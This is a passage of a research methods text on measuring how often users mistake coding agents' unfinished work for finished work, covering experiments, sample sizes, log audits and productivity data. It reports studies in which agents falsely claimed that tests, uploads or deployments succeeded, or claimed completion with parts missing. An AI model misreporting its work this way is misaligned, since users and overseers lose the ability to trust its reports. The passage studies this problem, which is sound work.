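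These percentages seem to include the sound explanations, since people flagged the three kinds of flawed explanation about 58% of the time on average. A confident tone may therefore have reduced false alarms as well as correct ones, and we can't tell from the overall percentages whether people became worse at spotting errors or just less willing to object. People caught 39% of omissions, compared with 69% of contradictions, and tone seemed to matter most for omissions. Failing to mention a gap in a work report is also an omission, but judging a program differs greatly from judging a moral argument.

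The closest evidence on programmers comes from a study of code comments. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) randomly gave 173 programmers AI-written solutions with or without explanatory comments. The comments affected how closely the programmers' submissions resembled the AI's solution, regardless of expertise. However, copying a solution is weak evidence of believing it is correct, and the study did not use a coding agent's report.

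Some changes in style may make little difference. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), making the chatbot warmer did not significantly change how often people reached the right answer after it gave a wrong one. The estimate was imprecise, so the experiment doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

### Hiding the agent's name

Users may believe agent B's report because they have heard that B is good. To measure this effect, researchers can show the same code and report under A's name, B's name or no name, and compare how much users believe the report in each case. They can measure the effect of wording by comparing how much users believe different reports shown without a name, provided that users don't recognize the agent from its style. To check this, researchers can ask users at the end to guess which agent wrote the report.

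An assistant's track record can strongly affect whether people accept its answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) varied how helpful an assistant had been before people consulted it again. They adopted its answer in 95% of trials if it had been helpful, 80% if its record was mixed and 61% if it had been unhelpful. People answered these survey questions correctly only about half the time on their own, so they had little other basis for judging the assistant's answers. A user who can run the code might rely less on the assistant's track record.

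Experiments with programmers have mostly compared code labeled as AI-written with code labeled as human-written, and the results are mixed. The complexity experiment also showed each participant one of these labels, with no detectable effect on whether they accepted incorrect revisions. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Developer Behaviors in Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, told half of 28 developers that a language model had written the code. According to Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, those developers put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better.

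*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed code that people had written. The researchers labeled some passages as the work of "CodeForgeAI", a fictional tool, so that experience with a real product would not affect the result. They rotated the labels so that each passage appeared both with and without one. Participants looked at labeled passages for longer but did not scan them more thoroughly. The study did not measure whether participants found more faults in those passages.

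Developers may not treat AI-assisted code the way they say they do. In a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman and colleagues, 65% said they initially trusted AI-written contributions less than human ones, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review the same four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels saying whether the author was junior or senior and whether they had used AI. The AI label made no detectable difference to ratings of the code or its author, but engineers rated the same code as better when the label said the author was senior.

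The seniority result resembles the problem with agents, because senior authors may also write better code. Earlier research at Google found that senior engineers had about 62% lower odds of facing strong pushback in code review. Records alone can't show whether their work was better or their reviewers were more lenient. By comparing the Google result with their own, Butler and colleagues estimate that leniency towards identical code could explain about a third of the difference. The estimate is rough because it puts experimental ratings and workplace pushback on a common scale. A crossed experiment with two agents would allow a similar estimate without combining different studies.

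None of these coding experiments compares the names of two agents. A label that says "AI" also means little to engineers who use AI every day, but they might react strongly to the name of an agent that failed them last week.

### Unable to find the fault, or not looking

Two users can hold the same false belief for different reasons. One tries the export on several customers and never thinks of testing a large one. The other knows how to test it but doesn't bother. A simple model separates these cases. Let a be the chance that a user obtains evidence that would reveal the fault, and b the chance that they recognize what it means. If users who don't recognize the fault believe the task is finished, then:

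F = 1 − a × b

An F of 57.5% could come from a = 50% and b = 85%, where the main problem is that users lack evidence, or from a = 85% and b = 50%, where the main problem is that they misread it. Showing every user a revealing test result would raise a to 100%, which would lower F to 15% in the first case but only to 50% in the second.

The silent-defect tasks that Dissanayake and colleagues studied fit the first case more closely. Their counts of revealing evidence and recognized defects put a at about 49% and b at about 86%. But participants who thought of the right test were probably also better at interpreting the result, so giving everyone the same evidence might help less than the model predicts.

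Random assignment avoids this problem. Researchers could divide users into four groups:

- Users who check the work as they normally would.
- Users who receive a bonus for judging the task correctly.
- Users who have to spend an extra ten minutes checking before they answer.
- Users who see the result of a test on a customer with 140 invoices, including the number of rows in the file.

If the bonus lowers F, at least some users could have found the fault but chose not to make the effort. If the test result lowers F but the bonus and the extra time don't, users couldn't think of the right test. If F stays high even with the test result, they can't interpret the evidence. Users with the finished export should receive the same treatments, with a test result showing all 140 rows. Otherwise, users could infer that something was wrong just from being shown a test result.

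Extra time may achieve little if users repeat the same checks. One participant in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle edge cases, which left the agent to decide what might be wrong. Time without typing may be more useful. Participants were not typing for 62% of the time they spent on silent defects they resolved, compared with 43% for those they missed. They may have been reading or thinking, but the pauses weren't assigned at random, so the difference doesn't show that pausing helped.

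### When not checking is reasonable

Some users notice a warning sign and carry on. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched a participant realize that the agent was not looking up an aquarium's prices on the official website. The participant said this defeated the point, then decided, "I'm just gonna trust it". Several participants in a later study wanted a less demanding way to check low-stakes tasks, because in everyday life they would not make the effort the study required.

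This can be a sensible choice. Checking is worthwhile if the expected saving exceeds its cost:

chance that the task is unfinished × chance that the check finds the fault × extra cost of finding it later > cost of the check

Suppose that a check takes 15 minutes and finds half of all faults, and that a fault takes two hours longer to fix after hand-off. The expected saving from checking is 0.40 × 0.5 × 120 = 24 minutes with agent A, which leaves 40% of tasks unfinished, but only 9 minutes with agent B, which leaves 15% unfinished. Users should therefore check agent A's work but not agent B's. Users who follow this rule will miss more of agent B's faults, and F will rise even though they understand both agents perfectly.

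One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees described a similar change. This person examined the system's work at first, then decided "I can offload this" once it seemed to be doing well.

The conclusion changes when a fault would do more harm. If it would expose other customers' invoices and take 40 hours to fix, checking agent B's work saves an expected 180 minutes. A user who thinks the chance of a fault is 1%, rather than 15%, would calculate a saving of 12 minutes and skip the check. Here the user chooses not to look because they are overconfident.

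The user's stated probability helps tell these cases apart. Users who skip the check and say that agent B's work is 85% likely to be finished have judged the risk correctly, although researchers using a yes-or-no question would still record a false belief whenever the work turned out to be unfinished. Users who skip it and say 99% are overconfident. Researchers should also record how serious users think a hidden fault would be, and randomly vary the stakes where they can, for example by deducting more from the payment for some missed faults than for others.

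### How many judgments a study needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether replacing agent A's report with the neutral one lowers F from 57.5% to 45%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the number of judgments in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.575 × 0.425 + 0.45 × 0.55] / (0.575 − 0.45)² ≈ 247

These must be judgments of unfinished tasks, because finished ones provide no information about F. The formula also treats every judgment as independent, but one user's judgments will tend to resemble one another because some people are more careful than others. If each user judges six unfinished tasks and the within-person correlation is 0.1, the researchers have to multiply the number of judgments by 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.5, which brings it to about 370 judgments, or 62 people, in each group. A correlation of 0.3 would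 raise this to about 103 people.

If half of the tasks are finished, each person has to judge 12 tasks. Comparing all three reports would take 186 people, and more if the researchers correct for multiple comparisons. Testing whether the report affects beginners more than experts would take about four times as many judgments in total as comparing two reports, if the two effects differ by 12.5 points.

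Planting defects keeps the number of tasks manageable. If researchers relied on agents' natural failures instead, they would need about 925 tasks from agent A and nearly 2,500 from agent B to collect 370 judgments of unfinished tasks.

Adding participants doesn't make up for having too few faults. In *The Decision to Verify*, when the chatbot was wrong, the variance between questions was more than three times the variance between people (3.46 versus 1.04), apparently because one question was especially hard. Results from six planted faults could similarly be precise for those six but generalize poorly to other faults. Researchers should use a few dozen faults if they can and pair every fault with every report, so that an easy fault doesn't favor one report. The analysis should also account for variation between faults, which will usually raise the number of judgments needed.

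### Dropout and learning

Random assignment makes the groups comparable only if people stay in them. Users who have to spend extra time checking may give up more often, and those who remain may be unusually patient. Suppose 6 of the 62 people in one group leave before judging anything, and the other 56 believe that 45% of the unfinished tasks are finished. Across all 62, F could be anywhere from about 41%, if those who left would have recognized every unfinished task, to 50%, if they would have recognized none. Researchers should report this range and the number who left each group, and analyze everyone else in their assigned group, even those who didn't spend the extra time checking.

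People also learn during a study. Someone who catches agent B in a false claim may distrust every later report, including agent A's. Park and colleagues avoided this by showing each person a single explanation, but doing so here would require 247 people in each group instead of 62. As a compromise, researchers can give each person several tasks but only one agent's reports, vary the order of the tasks, and withhold the results until the end. They can then check whether the findings change when they analyze only each person's first task.

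Order also matters when the same person sees both conditions. Khojah and colleagues assigned four people to each of eight orders so that practice and tiredness affected labeled and unlabeled code about equally. This balances gradual changes but wouldn't remove suspicion that carries over from one report to the next.

### Decisions to make in advance

Preregistration means publishing the plan before collecting data. For a crossed experiment, researchers should specify the main comparison, the standard for finished work, the rule for unsuitable pairings, the number of participants and the treatment of dropouts. They should also specify how they will classify "not sure" answers, since counting them as belief or doubt could change F by several points.

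Butler and colleagues did not preregister their experiment. Partway through, they began requiring at least one comment per review because some engineers had left none, even on code with planted bugs. They reported the change and adjusted for it, but preregistration would have let readers see which decisions were made before the data were collected.

They also didn't ask each engineer whether they noticed the AI label. Engineers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 pieces of feedback on code with the AI label and 7 of 236 on code without it, so at least some read it. Others may have overlooked it, which would make its effect look smaller. A study of work reports should ask users what the report said about missing work, but only after they say whether the task is finished. If most users never read the report, it can't have caused their false beliefs.

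### Results that would count against illusory completion

The plan should specify which results would support the idea that users mistake unfinished work for finished work, and which would count against it. Some results that look negative would count against only one possible cause. If F is equally high with agent A's report and the neutral one, users still hold false beliefs, but agent A's report isn't the cause. If F differs between the agents overall but is the same for matched faults, the agents leave different kinds of faults, and their reports may be equally persuasive.

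Stronger evidence against it would be a low F for silent defects like those agents really leave, with users checking as they normally do. Users might also knowingly risk accepting unfinished work. Suppose those who accept the faulty export say that they never tested it on a large customer and give it a 60% chance of being finished. If about 60% of such tasks are finished, they understood the risk they were taking.

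To show that a difference is negligible rather than merely undetected, researchers should decide beforehand on the smallest effect that would matter, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies below it. Butler and colleagues found no significant effect of the AI label, and their interval also excluded a penalty as large as the one an earlier study had found at a Chinese technology company. Showing that F is low also requires users to judge many failed tasks. If 60 users each judge one unfinished task and all notice that it is unfinished, the true F could still be as high as about 5%.

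## Using session logs and company records

Experiments can show why users believe that unfinished work is finished, but the researchers choose the tasks, the faults and often how much users check. To find out how often users make this mistake in ordinary work, researchers need records of that work, such as session logs and the company's task lists, code reviews and version history.

### What the records contain

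Suppose that the owner of the invoicing website accepts the export, and a customer reports missing invoices three weeks later. Several records might then show that something went wrong:

| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Objection during the session | The user noticed a problem | The user may be wrong, or may have changed the requirements |
| Reopened task | Someone decided that closed work was unfinished | Many teams file a new bug instead |
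| Reverted change | Someone removed the agent's code | People also remove sound code when plans change |
| Later repair | A fault remained after hand-off | The user may have known about it |
| Time until someone finds the fault | How long a false belief could have lasted | The user may have realized earlier and done nothing |

Discarded code is especially weak evidence of a fault. Tang and colleagues cite an analysis of SWE-chat that found only 44% of agent-written code remained in the versions developers finally saved. Much of the rest may have been drafts that nobody mistook for finished work.

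Researchers also have to work out which changes came from an agent. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) lists the traces that agents leave on the code-hosting site GitHub, such as settings files, author names and labels. The traces differ by agent. In October 2025, a search for Codex's email address found about 300 saved changes, while a search for its usual branch name found 2.1 million matches. Researchers who looked only at author names would have missed almost all of Codex's work.

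Some checking leaves no trace in the code's history. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) describes Delta, a tool in which developers review and integrate changes inside their conversations with agents. A researcher looking for reviews in pull requests would find none for this work, even if the developer had checked it carefully.

### Tang and colleagues' 20,574 sessions

The largest study of objections used two collections of logs from public projects, covering September 2024 to April 2026. Tang and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.4, read each session as a whole, pick out episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back, and support each episode with quotations. In a second pass, the model rejected episodes that the quotations didn't support, which removed almost half and left 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of those and judged 93% genuine.

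The second pass was necessary because the model had flagged behavior as bad even when the developer had not complained about it. The measured rate also depends heavily on what counts as an objection. Tang and colleagues found about 5 episodes per 100 user messages in command-line sessions and 13 per 100 in code editor sessions, but one episode can include several complaints about the same problem. The SWE-chat analysis they cite found that users pushed back in 41% of turns.

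Of the 16,118 episodes, 22.58% (about 3,640) involved inaccurate self-reporting. Typically, the agent said that an upload, test or deployment had succeeded, and the next message showed that it had not. In more than a quarter of these episodes, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction, for example by reporting that it had met a condition when it hadn't. The 22.58% is a share of the problems that developers objected to, not of all sessions.

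Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, but the share involving inaccurate self-reporting rose. The rise was statistically significant overall, but not within editor or command-line sessions alone. Inaccurate self-reporting was more common in command-line sessions (26.66% of episodes, against 20.36% in editor sessions), and these sessions made up more of the later data, which probably explains part of the rise. Inaccurate self-reporting can also become less frequent per message while its share of episodes rises. For example, if episodes fell from 100 to 60 per 1,000 messages and the share rose from 20% to 25%, the number involving inaccurate self-reporting would fall from 20 to 15.

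Only 9.33% of episodes of all kinds had a resolution visible in the logs. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. Developers took over in 5.52%, and agents corrected themselves in 2.99%. The true share of self-corrections is probably higher, because an agent that fixes its mistake before the developer objects leaves no episode to count. Some of the other 90.67% of episodes may also have been resolved, since people complain about failures more reliably than they confirm that a fix worked.

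### Auditing the sessions without objections

Counting objections misses users who still believe a false report, so the count can fall when reports become more convincing. Tang and colleagues also note that some kinds of problems are more likely than others to provoke an objection.

The missing cases may also be the more serious ones. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) showed 73 experienced users descriptions of ways agents can fail the people who delegate work to them. The failures that users rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. Because users were judging descriptions, the study did not test which failures they actually notice.

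Surveys also capture only the false completion claims that users discover. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 41% of developers said they often encountered agents claiming completion while parts were missing or broken.

The remedy is to audit a random sample of the sessions in which nobody objected, much as Yang and colleagues checked a sample of reports regardless of whether users had challenged them. Suppose a company has 1,000 sessions that ended in a claim of completion. In 60 of them, the user objected that the claim was false, and graders agree. The company then picks 200 of the other 940 at random, restores each project to its state when the report arrived, and grades it against the written requirements. If 30 of the 200 prove unfinished, the estimated total is:

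60 + 940 × (30 / 200) = 60 + 141 = 201

Counting objections would have found fewer than a third of the unfinished sessions. Allowing for sampling error, the total could plausibly be between about 160 and 250. The range would be wider if the sessions came from only a few projects, because problems cluster within projects. Tang and colleagues found that a session had a 52% chance of containing an episode if the previous session in the same project had at least one, compared with 34% if it had none.

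Companies can make an audit more efficient by auditing a larger share of suspicious sessions. Suppose someone later repaired the agent's code in 140 of the 940 sessions. Graders audit 100 of these and find 50 unfinished, then audit 100 of the remaining 800 and find 9. The estimated number of unfinished sessions is 140 × 0.50 + 800 × 0.09 = 142, almost the same as before. The company has to weight the two groups by their size, because applying the combined rate of 59 in 200 to all 940 sessions would give an estimate of 277.

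### Silence is not belief

The audit estimates how many unfinished sessions drew no objection from the user, but not how many users wrongly believed the task was complete. A user may say nothing because they have fixed the problem by hand, abandoned the task or decided that a partial result is good enough. Some never look at the work and have no opinion on whether it is finished.

Asking users at hand-off whether the work meets every requirement supplies the missing data. Since the question can itself make users check more, the company could put it to a random half of users and draw the audit sample from their sessions. Suppose that in 21 of the 30 unfinished sessions, the user had answered yes. Applying this 70% to all 141 gives the following estimate:

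| What the user did | Unfinished sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected to the false claim | 60 | 30% |
| Said nothing and believed the work was finished | 99 | 49% |
| Said nothing but did not believe it | 42 | 21% |

The false-belief rate is therefore about 49%. If the company counted every silent user as deceived, the rate would be 70%. The estimate of 99 is based on only 30 answers, so the true number could be anywhere from about 73 to 118.

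### More code without more finished features

Company records can cover far more people than an audit. Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton used data from Jellyfish, a company that tracks engineering teams' work. The data covered more than 700,000 employees at over 700 companies from 2021 to March 2026, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard* reports that the economists worked out when each company began using AI tools, then compared changes before and after adoption across companies that adopted at different times.

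| Measure | Change after companies adopted agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% |
| Pull requests | +23% |
| Completed tasks and major features | No statistically significant change |
| Average time from submitting a pull request to merging it | +49% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% |
| Share of employees who review code | +14% |

TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average review time rose from 7.03 days before to 10.48 days after. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled. Chen and Stratton conclude that code review has become the bottleneck. They found no change in the size or complexity of tasks, so companies don't seem to have completed the same number of tasks but made each one larger. A modest increase in completed tasks could still have gone undetected. According to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de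 programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026), the researchers also caution that many companies are still working out how to use agents.

Jellyfish proposed other explanations when it described an earlier, smaller version of the study. Engineers may use the time they save to test or to work on old problems in the code, and companies may give agents mostly low-risk maintenance work.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), economists at MIT and the Wharton School, found a similar pattern in a study of more than 100,000 individual developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, because many apparent non-adopters in the same year were probably using AI privately. After developers adopted agents that work alongside them, they produced 741% more lines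 of code and 65% more pull requests, but only 20% more releases (versions of the software packaged for people to use).

The explanation that Demirer and colleagues propose is that each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as review. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of:

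[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Here θ is how strongly the next stage's output initially depends on the earlier stage, and σ is how easily extra code can replace human effort. They estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ were 0.5, producing 8.41 times as much code would raise the next stage's output by only 26%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by about the same amount.

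Slow human stages can therefore produce a large gap between code and releases even if nobody wrongly believes that work is finished. But in the model, AI output is useless until someone reviews it, so the model cannot represent unfinished work that people accept by mistake. The researchers also could not measure the quality of the releases directly.

### Slow review or unfinished work

Illusory completion could be one reason review takes longer. A developer may submit the invoice export believing it is finished, and a reviewer may then find the limit of 100 and send it back. The share of requests sent back nearly doubled, which is consistent with this explanation. The share could also have risen because reviewers were asking for tidier code, or because developers were knowingly submitting rough drafts.

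The unchanged number of completed tasks is poor evidence of illusory completion, because teams usually mark a task as complete when somebody believes it is. False beliefs would raise the count until someone reopened the tasks. More detailed records could help separate the explanations:

| Data | If human review is simply slow | If developers submit unfinished work as finished |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's stated belief before submitting | Usually correct | Often wrong |
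| Where the extra days go | Waiting for a reviewer, or reading sound code | Correcting and resubmitting the work |
| Reasons for sending work back | Mostly style or design | Missing or broken requirements |
| Faults per change after merging | No more common than before | More common if reviewers miss them too |

The developer's stated belief matters most because only that can show whether they knew the work was unfinished. The other records narrow down how much of the delay false beliefs could explain. Suppose 2.5 of the 3.45 extra days pass before a reviewer first opens the request. Corrections to that request can then directly account for at most the remaining 0.95 days. Corrections could still add to the earlier wait indirectly, because time spent correcting one request makes the others wait.

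The increase in pull requests may not fully explain the delay. There are 23% more pull requests and 14% more people reviewing them, so each reviewer has about 8% more requests. That could lengthen the queue considerably if reviewers were already busy, but the extra comments and corrections suggest that each request also takes more work.

Companies also need to track changes that skip review. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* cites a 31.3% increase in pull requests merged without any review during periods of high AI use. The data come from Faros AI, which sells tools for analyzing developers' work. When a change skips review, the user's own belief that the task is complete may be the last check before the code goes live.

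### Using model releases as natural experiments

A sudden change of model can serve as a natural experiment. If a company switches all its developers to a new model overnight, the people, projects and waiting tasks are almost the same the next morning, so a jump in the completion rate or the false-belief rate is probably due to the switch. The comparison is more convincing if some teams get the model two weeks later, because their results in those two weeks show whether a deadline or holiday would have changed the rates anyway.

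This identifies the combined effect of everything that changed that night, including any update the company made to the agent's interface. Separating the effect of the new model's code from the effect of its reports requires a crossed experiment. If developers choose when to switch, those who switch early may differ from the rest.

The logs also have to record which model did the work. Tang and colleagues could not compare models because one of their two collections lacked this information and, in the other, Claude models produced 94.9% of the annotated responses.

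Objections are a particularly poor basis for these comparisons. Suppose objections fall from 60 to 30 per 1,000 sessions after the switch, but an audit still finds that 15% of the other sessions are unfinished. The estimated total of unfinished sessions falls only from 201 to about 176, or by about an eighth. To confirm such a small improvement, the company would need to audit far more than 200 sessions both before and after the switch.

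### When users delegate harder tasks or check less

The comparison becomes harder to interpret as users adjust to the new model, because they may start giving it tasks they would previously have done themselves or put off. Mittal and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which users delegated a task in 27% of interactions in January 2025 and 39% that August. Respondents in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) described giving agents work in unfamiliar code and technologies, where faults may also be harder for them to see.

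Harder tasks can make a better model look worse:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks finished | 90% | 95% |
| Hard tasks finished | 40% | 60% |
| Share of tasks that are hard | 20% | 60% |
| Overall completion rate | 80% | 74% |

The new model completes a larger share of both easy and hard tasks, but its overall completion rate is lower because users give it more hard ones. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, the new model would have completed 88% of them. Researchers can calculate this adjusted rate if they classify tasks by difficulty in the same way before and after the release. They shouldn't judge difficulty by whether the agent succeeded, because hard tasks that only the new model can complete would then be classified as easy, which would hide some of the improvement.

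The type of work also matters, so researchers could compare the two models within each of Anthropic's nine kinds of Claude Code session, which include building something new, fixing something broken and planning a change. They should also compare the models within the same project where possible. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), differences between projects accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long pull requests took to resolve.

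Users may also check less as they come to trust the new model. Suppose the false-belief rate is 50% before the release, 50% in the first week and 65% three months later. If the faults are equally visible throughout, the rise is more likely to come from changes in checking than from a trait the model had at release. Logs can help test this by recording how long users wait before accepting the work, which files they open and which tests they run. As the previous section explained, checking less can be a sensible response to a better agent, so researchers also need users' stated probabilities to tell whether users have become overconfident.

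A short comparison period avoids most of these adjustments, but users may behave unusually at first, perhaps testing a new model more carefully out of curiosity. Researchers can report results for both the first weeks and the later months. Running every new model on the same set of old tasks would also show how much the agent has changed, independently of what users now ask it to do.

### Faults that nobody has found yet

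Recent work looks better in the records than it is, because people have had less time to find its faults. If by December teams have reopened 12% of the tasks completed in January and 4% of those completed in November, the lower rate is not evidence that agents or users improved, since the November tasks have been in use for only weeks.

The simplest solution is to count only faults found within a fixed period, such as 30 days, and leave out tasks more recent than that. This misses faults found later, such as an export that fails only for large customers, which may take months to cause trouble. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when they have followed some patients for longer than others, makes better use of the data.

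Suppose that people find faults in 10 of 100 tasks during the first month. Of the other 90 tasks, 40 are too recent to have a second month of records. Among the remaining 50, people find faults in 5 during the second month. The estimated share of tasks with a known fault after two months is:

1 − (90 / 100) × (45 / 50) = 19%

Dividing the 15 known faults by 100 tasks would give 15%, but this treats the 40 recent tasks as if they had already passed the second month. The calculation assumes that the recent tasks resemble the older ones, which may be false if the agent changed in between.

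Neither method counts faults that nobody finds. People find more faults in features they use often, so a drop in reported faults may just mean that fewer people use what the agents build. Demirer and colleagues found that new apps became more common in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. A random audit soon after hand-off avoids waiting for someone to come across a fault.

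### Protecting users and their code

Session logs can contain passwords, customers' details and confidential code, along with messages that users never expected a researcher to read. Tang and colleagues used only logs that developers had made public. They removed names, email addresses, phone numbers and login credentials from the episodes they extracted, and did not republish the raw conversations. These steps protect people better than copying everything into a new collection would. But using only public logs restricts the study to developers willing to work in public, and the researchers acknowledge that their data underrepresents private projects and work inside organizations.

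A company can study its own private sessions, but graders need to see the code and requirements, so removing names is not enough to protect privacy. The graders could work inside the company and release only totals, leaving out groups so small that colleagues could identify someone. Users should know what the company records and be able to refuse. Researchers should report how many refuse, since those users may check their work differently from those who take part.

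Managers should not see individual answers to the hand-off question. A developer who expects a false "yes" to count against them may answer "not sure" about everything, and the answers would then measure how cautious developers are around their managers.
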